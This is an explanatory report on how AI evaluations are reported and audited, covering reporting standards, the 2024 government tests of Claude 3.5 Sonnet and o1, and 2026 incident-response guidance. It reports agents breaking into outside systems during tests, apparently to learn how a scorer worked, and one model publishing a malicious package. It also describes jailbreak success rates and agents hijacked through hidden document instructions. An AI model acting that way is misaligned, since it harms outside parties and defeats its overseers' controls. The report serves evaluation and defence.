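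Practice 3.2, on sharing the details and data of an evaluation, suggests only that evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results give the outcome for each question, which can reveal a weakness that the average hides. Suppose a model answers 83 of 100 drug questions correctly, but only 3 of the 15 about blood thinners. Its accuracy is 20% on those and 94% on the other 85. A pharmacy that sees this can send questions about blood thinners to a person.

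Releasing transcripts is only an "emerging" practice in NIST's draft. Princeton University researchers want NIST to treat it as a prerequisite for judging whether an agent is safe and follows its rules. In their study, an LLM checked each transcript against set rules, such as verifying a customer's identity, then quoted the evidence for any violation and rated its severity. They couldn't have done this with final scores alone. NIST asked commenters which of the draft's practices are emerging and which are established, so a final version could describe transcripts differently.

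Under Practice 3.3, reports should qualify their claims so that they go no further than the test supports. The Princeton researchers suggest three further qualifications. A report shouldn't present a single successful run as proof that a model can do a task reliably, or treat a gain in accuracy as a gain in reliability. It should also distinguish between a model that assists a person and one that works alone. An agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough for a pharmacist who checks its orders but not for a pharmacy that sends them automatically.

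### How much more STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to develop STREAM. It has 28 criteria in six groups: relevance to a threat, test construction and scoring, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Some criteria are alternatives, so no ordinary test has to meet all 28. One with an LLM judge and a human baseline, for example, has to meet 23.

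STREAM goes furthest beyond the official guides in asking reports to interpret their scores. It requires a report to explain whether the result could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. For full credit, the report must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them, and state whether the evaluator chose them before the test.

In one of the sample texts, the evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill in solving laboratory problems. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has this skill, because multiple-choice questions are easier than laboratory work. A reader who sees only a score of 72% would not know that it is minor evidence.

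McCaslin and colleagues also ask for information that neither the Network nor ISED requests. They want the report to state what would have disproved its conclusion, how well the evaluators expect models to perform in the near future, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether they had any notable disagreements. The time for interpretation matters because companies often test models under commercial pressure. If staff had two days to interpret 30 tests, a reader should probably trust their conclusions less than if they'd had a month.

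All this information has to be in one document. If a company uses a public benchmark but doesn't include the original paper's human scores in its report, it gets no credit for them. This requirement makes the report longer but saves readers from piecing the evidence together.

A high STREAM score doesn't mean a test was good or a model is safe, since a report can get full marks for describing a badly flawed test. STREAM's first version isn't sufficient for red teaming or uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend STREAM to other subjects, such as cybersecurity. They also provide a three-page template for developers. ISED refers evaluators to a report template from CAISI and expects such templates to be used more.

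### What published results leave out

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that combines public test results with information about the models and benchmarks. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results according to the abstract, though the introduction gives 101,955 results.

Researchers checked whether evaluation results came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In a comparison of paired reports, developers had filled in none of these fields, while third parties had filled in 16.6%. The documentation for a typical benchmark covered 10.7% of the items the researchers looked for.

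For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. Without the settings, it is hard to tell whether such a difference comes from the prompt, the provider or a mistake.

These figures probably make the original reports look worse than they are. The tool takes its results from a shared repository, and an LLM extracted its benchmark descriptions from papers and catalogues. A field may therefore be empty because nobody copied the information from the original source. But anyone who uses such collections to compare models will still lack that information.

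A benchmark's name can also be too vague. Reuel and colleagues trace each score through up to five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to the metric. In their example, GPT-5's score of 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as included in the Artificial Analysis collection. Another score "on MATH" could come from different questions.

### What to withhold, and from whom

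ISED makes three exceptions to its default of openness. The first is for datasets with hazardous content, such as questions and answers about making weapons. Instead of publishing such a dataset, the evaluator should describe how they created and checked it, and can add harmless invented examples. The second is for findings from adversarial tests, because a full account of a successful jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) would let other people repeat it. The third is for test items that developers might later use to train models, because training on them would make the test useless.

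Commercial secrets are not on ISED's list, whereas the 2023 British paper lets evaluators withhold proprietary information. What evaluators should withhold also depends on the reader. ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted actors such as governments and oversight bodies, and the developer or owner of the system. Applied to the three exceptions, its advice looks roughly like this:

| Material | The public | Trusted actors | The developer |
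|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions and answers | How the evaluator made and checked them | The data, after vetting and if there is a legitimate need | The data, on the same conditions |
| Working attacks | A general description that doesn't reveal the method | The method, sent securely | The method, sent securely |
| Test items that could leak into training | A description and perhaps some of the items | The held-back items, for independent tests | Results, but not the held-back items |

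ISED doesn't state the bottom-right entry explicitly, but it follows from the worry that developers could train models on released questions or imitations of them. The developer should therefore receive details of working attacks but not secret test questions.

How many items to hold back is an open question. ISED thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion to reduce contamination substantially. A larger hidden set also makes it easier to detect contamination by comparing a model's scores on the public and hidden questions. Suppose an evaluator randomly divides 200 questions into 150 public and 50 hidden, and a model scores 83% on the public set and 70% on the hidden set. The gap is 13 ± 14 points, so it could be due to chance. With 100 questions in each set, the same scores would give a gap of 13 ± 12 points, just enough to count as evidence that the public questions had become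 easier for the model.

Withholding details can also hide a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the evaluator give the missing details to an independent party, such as an AI safety institute, and include a statement from that party in the report. An evaluator who does this loses no credit under STREAM. A statement such as "We received the questions" gives a reader much less assurance than "We read all the questions and found that they fit the threat".

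Evaluators can also black out part of a document instead of withholding all of it. One of STREAM's sample questions is about genetically modifying a pathogen. It omits the pathogen's name and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the structure of the task and the approximate length of the missing passages. They also learn that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty, so it isn't unusually easy or hard.

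### Rewriting a vague result

Suppose a draft report contains the sentence "The model scored 83% on a cyber benchmark." A reader can't tell from this whether the model is dangerous, or even what it did. STREAM is the fullest of the guides in the table, and most of its questions apply equally well to a cyber test. An invented passage that answers them might read:

> This test measures whether a model can exploit known flaws in web software without human help, which criminals with basic programming skills who want to break into small companies' networks often can't do themselves. It doesn't cover moving through a network or avoiding detection. The benchmark, WebFlaws 2.0, has 400 tasks, of which the evaluator chose 100 at random for the final score and used the other 300 to tune the prompt and tools. In each task, the model has to find a code hidden in a practice system, and software checks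 for an exact match. Two security engineers who had not written the tasks checked the answers by solving every one. The appendix contains the final prompt, a list of the tools and one task of average difficulty with the model's answer. With its safeguards switched off by the developer, Model B, version 2.1, scored 83% over five runs (95% confidence interval: 77% to 89%), at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 500,000 tokens per attempt. It solved 70 tasks in every run and 6 in none. It scored 12% with the safeguards on, and 74% with them off and the original prompt. Ten professional security testers, whom the evaluator recruited through an agency, averaged 71% with the same tools, two hours per task and a bonus for each success. Before the test, the evaluator registered that a score below 50% would be strong evidence against this capability and that a higher score would require tests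 on a realistic network. The result therefore doesn't rule out the capability, and the further tests have begun. Repeated failure in those tests would count against it. The evaluator expects the developer's next model to score above 90%. Staff had nine working days to interpret the results before release, and one of the four reviewers thought the tasks were too simple to be informative. The developer paid for the test. The evaluator has withheld all but the sample task because the others could leak into training data. A government institute has reviewed the withheld tasks, and its statement is in the appendix.

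The sentence about payment comes from ISED's minimum, because STREAM has no criterion for conflicts of interest. The score is still 83%, but readers now know that the model did better than the average professional on short tasks, and that the evaluator considers this a reason for more tests. They can also find weaknesses, such as the small sample of ten people. The Network advises that human baselines should be statistically robust, so a careful reader would want an interval for the 71% too.

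Good logs would already contain many of these facts. The evaluator has to plan for the rest early, because a threshold has to be registered before anyone sees the score, and recruiting ten professionals in the week before a release would be hard.

A low-risk test needs much less. For one of the models that the pharmacy is considering, a single paragraph could cover ISED's minimum:

> To help the pharmacy choose a model for its chatbot, the evaluator tested version 2.1 of Model B on 100 English-language questions that customers might ask about taking two non-prescription medicines together. The model ran with the pharmacy's instructions at a temperature of 0.7. Software compared its verdicts with a pharmacist's, and 83 were correct (95% confidence interval: 74% to 89%). The pharmacist also checked the software's marking on 30 answers and found no errors. The test doesn't cover doses or prescription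 medicines. The pharmacy paid for it, and the evaluator has no ties to the model's developer.

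## Judging a published government test: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1

In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before their public release: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet ("Sonnet" below), which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The scores are too old to show what AI can do now, but the two reports are long and detailed, so they are good material for learning to judge a government test.

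### Access, time and division of work

The institutes say they ran both tests during a "limited period" of access, but they don't give the number of days. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) mention agreements with leading AI companies only as a basis for more tests after release, and they don't describe the terms.

Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and interpretation. US AISI mostly used public benchmarks, while UK AISI combined public tasks with private ones. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024), US AISI also had help with o1 from experts at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for cyber, and at the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology.

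To see what the upgraded Sonnet added to what available models could already do, the institutes compared it with its June 2024 version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the reference models. Not every test included every reference model.

Many of the tests ran the model as an agent. At each step, the software sent the model the task, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it in a sandbox and added the result to the next prompt. Staff first tried this setup on a separate development set and fixed faults in the prompts and tools. The temperature was usually 1.

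The table gives the main scores. Each "±" is one standard error, not a 95% interval. Where a cell has two values, the report contradicts itself.

| Test | Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Cybench, 40 hacking challenges, pass@10 | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8 | 35% ± 8 |
| UK: cyber, "technical non-expert" level, pass@10 | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: cyber, "apprentice" level, pass@10 | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
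| US: MLAgentBench, improving AI models | 57% ± 7 | 46% or 48% | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Biology

US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical biology research, totaling 1,166 multiple-choice questions. The benchmark's developers had collected answers from experts with PhD-level knowledge. The experts had used software for two of the sets, one on DNA and protein sequences and one on cloning, so US AISI gave the models a Python environment with biology packages for those two sets.

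With these tools, Sonnet did slightly better than the experts on sequences, matched them on reading tables, and did worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and figures. The tools clearly helped with sequences but not with cloning. o1 matched the experts only on tables, although it also matched them on cloning when US AISI took the most common of 20 answers to each question.

The main LAB-Bench scores appear only in charts, so readers can't recover exact values. The cloning set has 33 questions, so a score near 50% would have a standard error of almost 9 percentage points.

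In its test of o1, US AISI also rewrote questions from five types of sequence task so that the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. Scores fell on four of the five. This suggests that models had benefited from eliminating wrong options, but strict marking also lowered scores. For example, o1 lost credit for answering 380 when the correct answer was 379, an error that might not matter much in a laboratory.

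None of these questions tested knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) state in the technical report on o1 that US AISI remains uncertain how the model's biological abilities translate into real-world risk. They suggest laboratory uplift studies as a better test. UK AISI ran its own biology tests on both models but did not publish the findings.

### Cyber

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. US AISI gave each model ten attempts per challenge and up to 100 messages per attempt. Sonnet's results were within measurement error of the best reference model's.

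o1 solved 18 of the 40 challenges. These included every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three on cryptography that none of the others did. In their summary, the institutes single out cryptography as the exception to o1's otherwise ordinary performance. The evidence for a general advantage is thin, however. Sonnet solved 14 challenges in the same round, so only four separate the two models, too few for statistical significance.

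UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them private, and had experts rate the skill each one required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years' experience in security. At apprentice level, Sonnet solved five of 14 challenges (36%) and its older version solved four (29%).

UK AISI also tested how much human help Sonnet needed. A tester gave hints or corrected the model's steps on three challenges that were at least partly at apprentice level. On one, Sonnet found two of the three weaknesses but couldn't exploit the cryptographic one even with hints. On another, it failed to write a working attack after the tester supplied the strategy and part of the code. These results are more informative than an unaided failure because they indicate that a novice with some guidance would probably still have been stuck.

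The o1 report has no such probing, and UK AISI says it couldn't assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had. The report also has an error in its main cyber result. The opening summary gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, equal to Sonnet's, while the detailed results and the web summary give 36%. The lower figure is probably right because it appears in more places, but it is also odd, since solving five of the 13 challenges would give 38%.

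### Software and AI development

In MLAgentBench, an agent tries to improve an AI model's quality or speed. US AISI converted the results to a scale on which the starting model scores 0% and the best human result scores 100%. If the starting model is 60% accurate and the best human version is 90% accurate, an agent that reaches 75% accuracy scores 50%.

Sonnet's average was 11 points higher than its older version's, but US AISI did not find the difference statistically significant. A month later, the institute tested Sonnet again as a reference model for o1, and Sonnet's score fell from 57% to 49%. The second report lists only eight of the nine tasks, but the missing task doesn't explain the drop, because Sonnet's average on the other eight fell from 58% to 49%.

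Each attempt could also now last 100 messages instead of 60, there were ten attempts instead of five, and US AISI tested the public version through Amazon's hosting service instead of the pre-release version. Chance could also account for much of the difference. The gap between Sonnet's 57% in the first report and o1's 48% in the second disappeared when US AISI tested both models under the same conditions.

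UK AISI's tasks ranged from repairing a faulty server to finding information in documents. The early version of o1 that it tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. This may have sharply lowered its score on one group of tasks, in which the tools themselves may contain bugs. O1 succeeded on 24% of attempts there, compared with 73% for the older o1-preview. Without that group, o1's software score would rise from 50% to 54%, and Sonnet's would fall from 67% to 66%. Sonnet would still lead, but the same problems may have affected o1's results on other tasks.

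UK AISI acknowledges that it ran some tasks fewer times than planned in its Sonnet tests and may have counted some technical failures as failures by the agent.

### Safeguards

The institutes published safeguard tests only for Sonnet. The jailbreaks they used were mostly public already or based on public techniques, and the institutes did not tune them to the new model.

An attack that UK AISI had developed against the older Sonnet got the new model to comply 78% of the time in a single attempt on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. With five attempts per request, the model complied at least once with 98% of the requests. The attack barely reduced the model's accuracy on difficult science questions, from 60.6% to 60.1%, so the jailbroken model was still about as capable. A simple template for attacking agents raised compliance with harmful tasks from 13% to 84%.

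US AISI used an LLM judge to rate how helpful the answers to harmful requests were, from 1 to 5. Without an attack, 98% of answers got a 1. Under each of four attacks, at least half got a 4 or 5.

The judge was a version of Sonnet that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests. Its ratings exactly matched those of US AISI staff on only 32 of 50 sample answers, though 47 were within one point. The judge gave 25 of the answers a 4 or 5, and staff gave 21 of those a 4 or 5 too, so the judge seems to score slightly high. Agreement may be lower on new answers, because staff had adjusted the judge's instructions using these same 50.

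For each combination of model, dataset and attack, UK AISI had people check at least 80 of the answers its own judge had marked as compliant, or all of them if there were fewer. These reviewers agreed with the judge more than 90% of the time. Outside the agent tasks, the report describes no similar check of answers marked as refusals, so the true compliance rates could be somewhat higher. None of these errors is large enough to change the conclusion that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker.

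### Auditing the two reports

A reader can apply most of the reporting fields from the previous section to these two reports.

Outsiders could repeat these tests only in part. Anyone can get the public benchmarks, and the reports give the temperature, the number of attempts and the message limits. US AISI also printed its judge's full instructions. But it changed the benchmarks' code, and the reports describe these changes without including the code. Nobody outside the institutes could repeat the tests that used UK AISI's private challenges or its unnamed attacks.

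The exact model tested is also uncertain. The institutes say they tested a pre-release version of Sonnet, but elsewhere they identify it by the name of the public version and give its release date as 10 October, 12 days before the actual date. They don't say whether Sonnet's safeguards were on during the capability tests. If they were, refusals may have lowered the scores.

**Elicitation** was reasonable for Sonnet and weaker for o1. On Cybench, cutting Sonnet's limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point, so a higher limit would probably not have helped much. o1 was still solving new challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off. The institutes changed their agents to work around o1's faults and reran the full tests, but they warn that a version of o1 better suited to using tools might score higher. They also tried only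 one basic agent design on each model and spent much less than they would have paid a person to do the same tasks.

UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its biology findings "at this time" and gave no reason. The details could help someone misuse biology, but UK AISI could have published a general conclusion without them. Withholding the names of working jailbreaks is easier to defend, since readers still get the success rates. For the o1 report, American government experts read transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the cyber tasks were and on the models' strengths, but the report omits those opinions.

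**Effect on release.** The institutes shared their findings with both companies before release, but the reports don't give the dates or mention any change that a company made in response. The institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a judgement on whether a model is safe to release. They published the findings 28 days after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but doesn't include their results.

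Neither report says whether the developer read a draft, could ask for cuts, or asked for any. The web summaries of both reports have also changed since publication. The Sonnet summary was last marked as updated in March 2025 and the o1 summary in February 2025, but neither notes what changed.

### Criticism and the institutes' answers

*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* is a reaction from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supports the institutes' work. It finds "significant shortcomings" in Sonnet's biology and safeguard results and calls the questions they raise alarming. This is a fair reading of the safeguard results, which both institutes reached separately, but it is less convincing for biology, where Sonnet did better than the experts on only one of five sets of multiple-choice questions.

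US AISI and UK AISI had already answered part of this in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). They described the findings as preliminary, noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' safeguards, pointed out that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and invited feedback from scientists.

The institutes themselves have criticized the method most harshly, and they acted on some of that criticism within a month. The Sonnet report recommends open-ended biology questions, and the o1 test included some.

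### Two government reports from 2026

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro and the British report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview are much shorter. DeepSeek had already released V4 Pro's weights, so CAISI's evaluation was not a pre-deployment test. The British test is closer to the 2024 exercises because Anthropic had not made Mythos Preview generally available.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. It improved on the 2024 reports by reproducing the developer's score on a science benchmark to check its own setup for mistakes, giving its limits in tokens, and comparing what the models cost to run. Anyone can also download the model it tested.

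Some of the evidence is harder to judge. CAISI gives a margin of error for overall ability but not for individual benchmarks, and it doesn't give the number of attempts per task. It says in a footnote that DeepSeek's 32% on hacking challenges is partly a statistical estimate, because it had results for only a subset. Readers have to look up the descriptions of several benchmarks in a report on older models, which CAISI announced in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

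UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers only hacking. The model solved expert-level challenges 73% of the time. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. It cautions that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result doesn't show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

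With ten attempts, the 95% interval for the success rate runs from 11% to 60%. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that UK AISI soon tested a newer version of the model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulated attack, on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The improvement on the first attack could be due to chance, but the earlier version had never completed the second.

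The four reports differ in what they disclose:

| | Sonnet (2024) | o1 (2024) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Mythos Preview (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 47 pages | 34 pages | Web page with appendix | Short web post |
| Subjects | Biology, cyber, software, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software | Cyber, software, science, reasoning, mathematics | Cyber |
| Agent design | Described in detail | Described in detail | Standard Inspect agent | Not described |
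| Limit per attempt | Mostly messages | Mostly messages | Tokens | Tokens |
| Number of attempts | Given | Given | Not given | Given |
| Uncertainty | Standard errors | Standard errors | Interval for overall ability only | Range of runs for the network attack |
| Results for single tasks | Many | Many | None | Two simulated attacks |
| Access period | "Limited" | "Limited" | Not applicable | Not stated |

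Disclosure has therefore decreased overall, although the 2026 reports are better on computing budgets and costs. The Mythos post omits the number of challenges at each level and whether safeguards were on. It refers readers to a separate paper for details of the simulated network.

Outsiders have had to piece together the evidence on Mythos from several sources. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* set out to gather all the public evidence after sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating. The sceptics argued, among other things, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch had not led to a catastrophe. A fuller government report would have made that comparison easier to check.

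The decline is clearest for unreleased American models. NIST's list of CAISI's publications, which may be incomplete, has no pre-deployment report on an American model after o1. The list runs to the DeepSeek report of May 2026, and CAISI had tested some unreleased models by then. The two institutes still publish together, and UK AISI lists a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The institutes' new focus on security may partly explain the change, but so could commercial secrecy or a lack of staff time.

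## What changed when the UK and US institutes turned toward security

The British and American institutes changed their names and missions in 2025. Several guides still in use date from before the change, so a tester who relies on one should know whether the institute that published it still endorses it.

### The new mandates

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government said the renamed institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team on criminal misuse, which it runs with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, which is hard to reconcile with the statement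 about bias unless the institute had already been doing little work on it.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June 2025 and said that earlier policy had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The new centre, CAISI, would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in foreign AI systems, and oppose what Lutnick considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology.

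In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, none of which contains the word "safety": wider use of AI in the American economy, an international environment that favours American AI, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries.

The later change to CAISSI seems to have been mostly one of vocabulary, since the centre's published tasks still closely follow Lutnick's list. ExecutiveGov reports that an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications and non-statutory documents. SI in these texts therefore means AI, not a system cleverer than people. Readers looking for American guidance now have to search for both terms and for new document numbers. For example, NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning was numbered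 AI 100-2, but the November 2026 draft is SP 2400-102.

### Which risks lost weight and which gained it

| Subject | Before the change | Since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | The 2023 British paper recommends testing for it | Outside UK AISI's focus; the White House wants references to diversity, equity and inclusion out of NIST's risk framework |
| Misinformation | Part of NIST's risk framework | The White House wants the references removed |
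| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Central to the British paper and to AI 800-1 | Still central |
| Crime such as fraud | No dedicated team at UK AISI | A joint team with the Home Office |
| Chinese models | Not a priority in the guidance | CAISI tests their abilities, security and censorship |
| Attacks on agents | US AISI published first experiments in January 2025 | Automated red teaming; NIST has planned guidelines |
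| Agents acting outside their task | Partly covered in the British paper; AI 800-1 excludes accidents | Joint incident practices, October 2026 |

The risk framework in the table is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general voluntary guide from 2023. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked for the deletions and for the removal of references to climate change. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as future work, and at the end of September its topic page still linked to the framework.

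The security focus has added new ways to test agents. CAISI built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. It then tested whether attackers could hijack an agent working there, for instance with instructions hidden in a document. A separate system uses evolutionary search to find stronger attacks, keeping those that work best and varying them. CAISI can then compare models by how much searching it takes to break each one. According to NIST, fixed security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt. Testers who have run only known attacks should therefore be cautious about calling an agent secure.

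### The unpublished red-teaming study

Wired reported in August 2025 on an American red-teaming study that NIST had completed but not published. The exercise took place over two days in October 2024 at a computer security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST's programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI ran it with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises AI tests. The teams attacked several systems, including Meta's Llama model and software for making video avatars, and found 139 new ways to make them misbehave, including by producing misinformation and leaking personal data.

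The participants used NIST's own risk framework for generative AI to classify what they found, and some of its categories were too loosely defined to be useful. For anyone who writes or uses guidance, this was the more important finding. The published report could have shown other red teams which parts of the framework needed work.

Wired's anonymous sources said NIST held back this and several other AI documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration. If so, the decision came around the change of president, months before the institute became CAISI. It may have reflected caution inside NIST rather than an order from the new leadership, but either way the guidance lost a practical test.

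At least one other case is similar. Lane (2025) notes in *Towards an Approach for Evaluating the Impact of AI Standards* that her report for NIST was approved for release as a public draft in November 2024 but was still unpublished when she posted it herself in June 2025. NIST seems to have published it in 2026 in its series for outside contractors. A missing document may therefore be late rather than suppressed, though a delay of more than a year suggests that publishing it was not a priority. NIST still listed the programme behind the red-teaming exercise among its activities in March 2026.

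### What to record and report after a test goes wrong

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly reached systems outside their tests. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. One model had published a malicious software package that ended up on 15 outside systems.

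TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* is an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, which sells security services and so has an interest in the subject. It counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or testing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half of them reached an outside party. The victims listed include the Australian government's Medicare portal and US State Department forms. The delays it cites are striking. OpenAI told Australia 84 days after the breach, and 72 days passed before anyone noticed that an Anthropic model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

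On 16 October, three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The agencies define an *SI control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A *near-miss* is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

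Suppose the pharmacy tests its ordering agent on a copy of the ordering system, but the agent finds a forgotten password and places real orders with a supplier. That would probably be a control incident, or a near-miss if a monitored gateway had blocked the orders. If the agent had placed the orders because of a hidden instruction in a supplier's message, it would be neither, because the agencies count actions that an attacker prompts as instructed. The pharmacy would still want to record it as a security failure.

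National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the evidence that the agencies want organisations to keep:

- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that allow someone to reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning;
- the model's weights, intermediate checkpoints and test environment, as far as the investigation needs them;
- actions and tool calls that the system rejected.

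An ordinary evaluation log doesn't meet all of these requirements. A user can alter an Inspect log, for example, so the evaluator would need a protected copy. Network logs recorded outside the test software are also useful, because they show what the agent reached, not just what it wrote.

People should verify the main facts, and any model that helps them should come from a different family than the one under investigation. Investigators also check similar agents for the same failure. Before a restart, the organisation tests whether its new controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's steps. It then records the decision to restart and the risk it has accepted, and writes an after-action report.

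The organisation notifies everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target, and shares timelines and transcripts with their responders. After meeting any legal duties to report, it can voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA about incidents and near-misses. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies also want details published, where appropriate, "as early as feasible". The phrase sets no deadline, so an organisation could defend a delay of 84 days.

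Each organisation also sets its own severity scores, because the agencies list a common scale only as future work, so one evaluator could report an event as minor and another could report the same event as serious. TechRadar also objects that the practices overlook the victims, none of whom was training or testing an agent. The practices are written for organisations that do train or test agents, but the agencies ask those organisations to notify victims and help the victims' responders.

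Guidance on AI incident response may soon supplement these practices. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces both a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants and plans to update the agency's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that NIST is considering one part on attacks and another on harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.

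### The draft on uplift

On 24 November 2026, NIST published the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, which covers uplift (how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it). The draft is open for comment through 22 February 2027.

An evaluator who can't wait for the final version can start from a randomised controlled trial, the design used in the pharmacy's uplift example. The participants should resemble the people the study is about, and markers should score the results without knowing who was in which group. If the subject is dangerous, the evaluator has to choose a harmless task that needs similar skills, and should explain how closely it matches the dangerous one.

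An uplift study's result depends on what the comparison group uses as well as on the model. If the group may use only printed leaflets, the study measures uplift over leaflets. To learn how much risk a new model adds, the evaluator should let the group use whatever people already have, such as search engines and older chatbots. The evaluator also has to prevent leaks between the groups. Suppose a chatbot raises success from 55% to 75%, but a quarter of the comparison group uses it too. That group's success rate rises to 60%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15.

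These studies need many participants. In the pharmacy example, with 40 people in each group, the 95% interval for the uplift is 20 ± 20 points, so the chatbot may have made almost no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real uplift of 20 points, the pharmacy would need nearly 90 people in each group. Recruiting them takes time, and the developer may replace the model before the study ends.

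A useful report would give the following details:

- how the evaluator recruited people, what they already knew and how many dropped out;
- what each group could use, for how long and with what training;
- the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on;
- the success rate in each group, with an interval for the difference;
- how the task differs from the real one.

Anyone who plans to comment on the draft could check whether it asks for all of these.

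### Did the guidance narrow?

There is good evidence that the turn toward security changed the institutes' work. The British government said bias was outside its institute's focus, although a model that screens tenants could discriminate against thousands of people without helping any criminal. The White House asked NIST to delete subjects from its main framework. NIST left AI 800-1 unfinished, and the red-teaming study went unpublished. American pre-deployment tests continued, but NIST's list of publications has no report on an American model after o1.

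Some of the government's criteria may not be public. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, claims that the administration uses a secret framework to evaluate which frontier models companies may release. A freedom-of-information request and lawsuit by the group Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records, which Marcus thinks reveal very little. If he is right, a developer could follow all the public guidance and still not know which tests its model has to pass.

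The older documents weaken part of this case. Even under the old mandate, AI 800-1 covered only deliberate misuse, and the joint tests of 2024 covered biology, hacking, software and safeguards but not bias. The institutes' own testing was therefore already fairly narrow. The clearest losses are in broader guidance, such as the British paper's advice on societal harms. The American guidance has become broader on agents that act without instructions.

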